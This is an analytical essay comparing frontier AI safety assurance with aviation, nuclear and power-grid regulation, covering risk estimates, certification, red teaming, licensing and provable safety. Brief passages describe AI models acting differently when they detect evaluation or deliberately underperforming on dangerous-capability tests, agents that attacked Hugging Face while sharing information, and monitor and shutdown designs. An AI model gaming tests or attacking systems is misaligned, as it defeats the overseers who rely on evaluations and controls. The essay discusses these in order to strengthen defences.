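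Such estimates are still very uncertain. Touzet and colleagues describe a method that multiplies three probabilities: that a dangerous capability exists, that someone misuses it, and that the misuse causes harm. With hypothetical values of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.01, the result is about 1 in 3,300. If each value could be three times too high or too low, the result could range from about 1 in 90,000 to 1 in 120. An estimate like this can help a developer decide which danger to work on first, but it is too uncertain to show that a risk is below 1 in a billion.

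### Approving something that changes

An aircraft is certified on the assumption that the manufacturer follows the approved design and the airline operates and maintains the aircraft by approved procedures. An AI model is easier to keep constant in one respect, because its trained weights do not wear out. But its abilities also depend on the tools, instructions and computing time that people give it. Campos and colleagues give the example of models that can read very long documents. A model that learned nothing dangerous in training may become dangerous when someone gives it relevant papers.

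Developers could repeat their tests after any major change of this kind and leave a margin for unforeseen improvements. The EU's Code of Practice asks for such a margin, but Ziosi and colleagues find that company thresholds often omit it. Neither measure helps much with a model that anyone can download, because strangers can retrain it.

Certification also depends on knowing where and how people will use the product. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) proposes a way to certify AI in aircraft that starts with an exhaustive list of operating conditions, such as weather and runway type, and how often each will occur. A hospital could probably compile a similar list for a model that summarises X-ray reports, but nobody could compile one for a model that writes software, gives medical advice and carries out online tasks for millions of people.

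Ziosi and colleagues write that companies build frontier models into one another's products and have no standard way to record who depends on whom. Regulators could approve particular uses instead of whole models. This would work well for a hospital, but would do little to stop a terrorist from using the same model for an unapproved purpose.

### Hazards that respond to the defence

Unlike a flood, an attacker looks for the weakest point in a defense. In one public competition in 2025, participants found more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies. A safeguard that blocks 99 percent of known attacks may therefore stop a much smaller share of the attacks people actually attempt, because attackers will concentrate on the other 1 percent and share what works.

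A model may also respond to being tested, whereas measuring a river does not change its level. The model may behave better when there are signs that it is being evaluated, or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. Touzet and colleagues expect such problems to make risk estimates less useful around the time models become dangerous enough to require firm guarantees.

Cybersecurity specialists have faced adaptive opponents for decades, and their data are thin too, because companies often don't disclose breaches. They take the attacker's point of view and ask what someone would want to steal and which route would be easiest. This is a good model for AI developers, but they can expect only limited protection from it, since determined attackers still break into well-defended companies. A society also cannot recover from an engineered pandemic the way a company can often recover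 from a data breach.

The financial models that cyber insurers use are a less encouraging precedent. Many assume that losses are independent and that very large ones are rare. Touzet and colleagues warn that these assumptions can understate the worst cases, which matter most for AI.

### Many copies of one model

In the example of the two aircraft computers, the risk was low because their failures were independent. Copies of an AI model are far from independent because they share the same training. A trick that defeats one will usually defeat the others, and a mistaken belief in one will probably appear in thousands. Unlike worn-out aircraft parts, the agents that attacked Hugging Face also shared information with one another.

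Identical aircraft share design errors too. The FAA therefore tells manufacturers to check for common causes, including errors in specification, installation and maintenance, before they treat failures as independent. AI developers could do the same before they count several safeguards as separate layers. A second copy of a model is a poor monitor for the first. A different model is better, though it may have learned similar things from similar data. A limit on network access is probably best, because a persuasive argument can change it only by convincing someone with permission to do so.

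Copying has one advantage for safety. A company that hosts its own model can correct a fault in every copy within hours, while an airline has to repair its aircraft one by one. The company loses this advantage once it publishes the model or someone steals it.

### Time and permission

Owners of the American grid had two decades to deal with failures in protection equipment, whereas OpenAI assessed Astra and approved its safeguards in 25 days. Some safeguards, such as a filter on a model's answers, are quick to add, but strong physical security and software repairs in thousands of hospitals take much longer.

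To save time, Campos and colleagues propose that developers do most of the work before the final training run. Developers would set their limits, build scenarios and use smaller models to predict which protections they will need. If the protections were not ready, development would stop. This is sensible, but it depends on forecasts of what the finished model will be able to do, and OpenAI's forecast was too low in July 2026.

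Nuclear and aviation regulators can also refuse permission, so an applicant who has not gathered enough evidence has to wait. The laws in Europe, California and New York described earlier do not require a company to get a licence before it trains or releases a frontier model. The EU can order a company to restrict or recall a model, but usually only after it is on the market. Voluntary promises are a weak substitute for licensing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) names six companies that had committed to publishing a safety framework but had not done so.

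A licensing authority could base its decisions on safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the safety case to the British nuclear industry in 1965, and several other industries have since adopted it. Developers can easily fill a safety case with favourable evidence, so the safety engineer Nancy Leveson suggests that the people writing one try to show that the system is unsafe. Ziosi and colleagues also doubt that safety cases suit a technology whose risks are numerous and poorly defined.

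A licence for public release would also come too late for some dangers, because companies often use their most advanced models internally first, and the 2026 break-ins happened during tests. The licence would have to cover testing and internal use as well, just as nuclear regulators license research reactors that will never sell electricity.

### Defences that work whatever the cause

These mismatches matter less for a defence that does not depend on predicting the accident. The FAA, for example, exempts certain emergency evacuation equipment from its probability rule, because people may have to leave an aircraft in too many different situations for anyone to calculate the odds. It requires particular design features or demonstrations of reliability instead.

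Regulators could treat some AI safeguards the same way. They would not have to agree on how likely a disaster is before requiring an isolated test environment, records that a model cannot alter, and a tested way to stop the model quickly. Inspectors could check compliance with such rules fairly easily.

Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data also looks like a general safeguard, since it should work however an attacker phrases a request. Safety engineers usually prefer removing a hazard to guarding against it. Ziosi and colleagues report early evidence that such filtering can leave a model without complex scientific knowledge, though it works less well against simpler tendencies such as abusive language. Knowledge removed after training is easier to restore. Even good filtering has the weakness that Campos and colleagues identified, since a user may be able to supply the missing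 knowledge in a long document.

No single defence covers every risk. A closed test environment does not stop a model from giving a customer bad advice, and a shutdown control helps only if someone notices the problem in time.

### Open-ended red teaming

Even with defences of this kind, someone still has to find the missing scenarios. Campos and colleagues propose doing this through open-ended red teaming. The testers would include outsiders with relevant expertise, enough time and good access to the model, and the developer would promise not to suppress their findings.

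The most useful part of the proposal is its process for handling findings, which would give AI companies a regular way to add new hazards to their list of scenarios. Testers would first sort the findings quickly, then examine the serious ones more thoroughly. If they discovered a new route to harm, the developer would add it to its scenarios and reassess the whole risk.

Red teaming is much better at finding hazards than at showing that none remain. If a dangerous behaviour appears in 1 of every 1,000 random test sessions, there is about a 61 percent chance that it won't appear in any of 500 sessions. Skilled testers should do better because they look where they expect trouble, but for the same reason they may all miss a danger that none of them expects. Ziosi and colleagues find that the quality of red teaming depends heavily on the testers' skill, and that red teaming regularly misses failures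 that appear after release.

Testers can also be less independent than they appear. In many early audits that companies called external, the developer chose and paid the auditor, and could sometimes block publication of bad results. Public funding and a legal right to publish would help. Testers who see only the model will also miss hazards within the company, such as a security team without the authority to order a shutdown.

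### AI with provable properties

Red teaming cannot provide the guarantees that Touzet and colleagues want for the worst outcomes. They call for research on AI designs that developers could mathematically prove to be safe. The best-known version of this approach, which David Dalrymple and others set out in 2024, has three parts: a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, a precise statement of what must not happen, and a program that checks a proof that the AI system will meet that requirement.

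Unlike a test, a proof can cover every case within its assumptions, including cases nobody thought to try. It also holds under repeated attacks, which can eventually get past a filter. Proof is already a natural approach for some properties. For example, engineers can state exactly what it means for a program to send no data outside a network, and can try to prove that the software around a model enforces this.

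It is much harder to define what it means for a model never to help anyone make a biological weapon. The definition would have to separate dangerous advice from ordinary biology, and the mathematical model of the world would have to include what people might do with the answer. Better tools for writing proofs would not solve this problem. An error in the definition or the mathematical model would also carry over into the guarantee. For example, a proof that a test environment is closed would have been of little use to Anthropic if it assumed the correct configuration and someone then installed the wrong one.

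Touzet and colleagues also see promise in interpretability, the study of a model's internal processes. If researchers could read these processes reliably, they might verify some safety properties of today's systems without replacing them. For now, proofs seem most useful for the software that contains, monitors and limits a model. Research on fully provable AI is worth funding, but regulators should not rely on such AI arriving before the next dangerous capability.

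### What research could repair

Some of the gaps between AI and the older industries are scientific, while others depend on laws or on how companies choose to sell their models:

| Feature of older systems | What could narrow the gap | What would probably remain |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers can calculate how the design behaves | Interpretability; proofs about surrounding software | Surprises in unfamiliar situations |
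| Long records of failure | Compulsory incident reports | Very little data on catastrophes |
| The product stays the same | New tests after major changes | Copies that strangers have retrained |
| Known site and use | Approval of particular uses | Misuse of general-purpose models |
| Hazards do not adapt | Tests that models cannot recognise | Human attackers who learn |
| Failures are independent | Safeguards of different kinds | Flaws common to every copy |
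| Time to build defences | Work before training; slower releases | Stolen models that nobody can recall |
| A regulator can say no | Legislation | Developers in other countries |

Research could help most with predicting what models will do and preventing them from gaming tests. Progress there would make both fixed tests and probability estimates much more trustworthy. The lack of licences and incident reports is a political problem that legislators could address without a scientific discovery.

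The gaps that seem inherent to frontier AI come largely from what makes it valuable. One model can do thousands of jobs, so its uses are hard to list. A company can also copy it almost for free, and its flaws spread to every copy. Developers could avoid some of these problems by selling models built for particular tasks, which would be much easier to certify, but they would give up most of what their customers pay for. Even if developers did this, human attackers would keep adapting.
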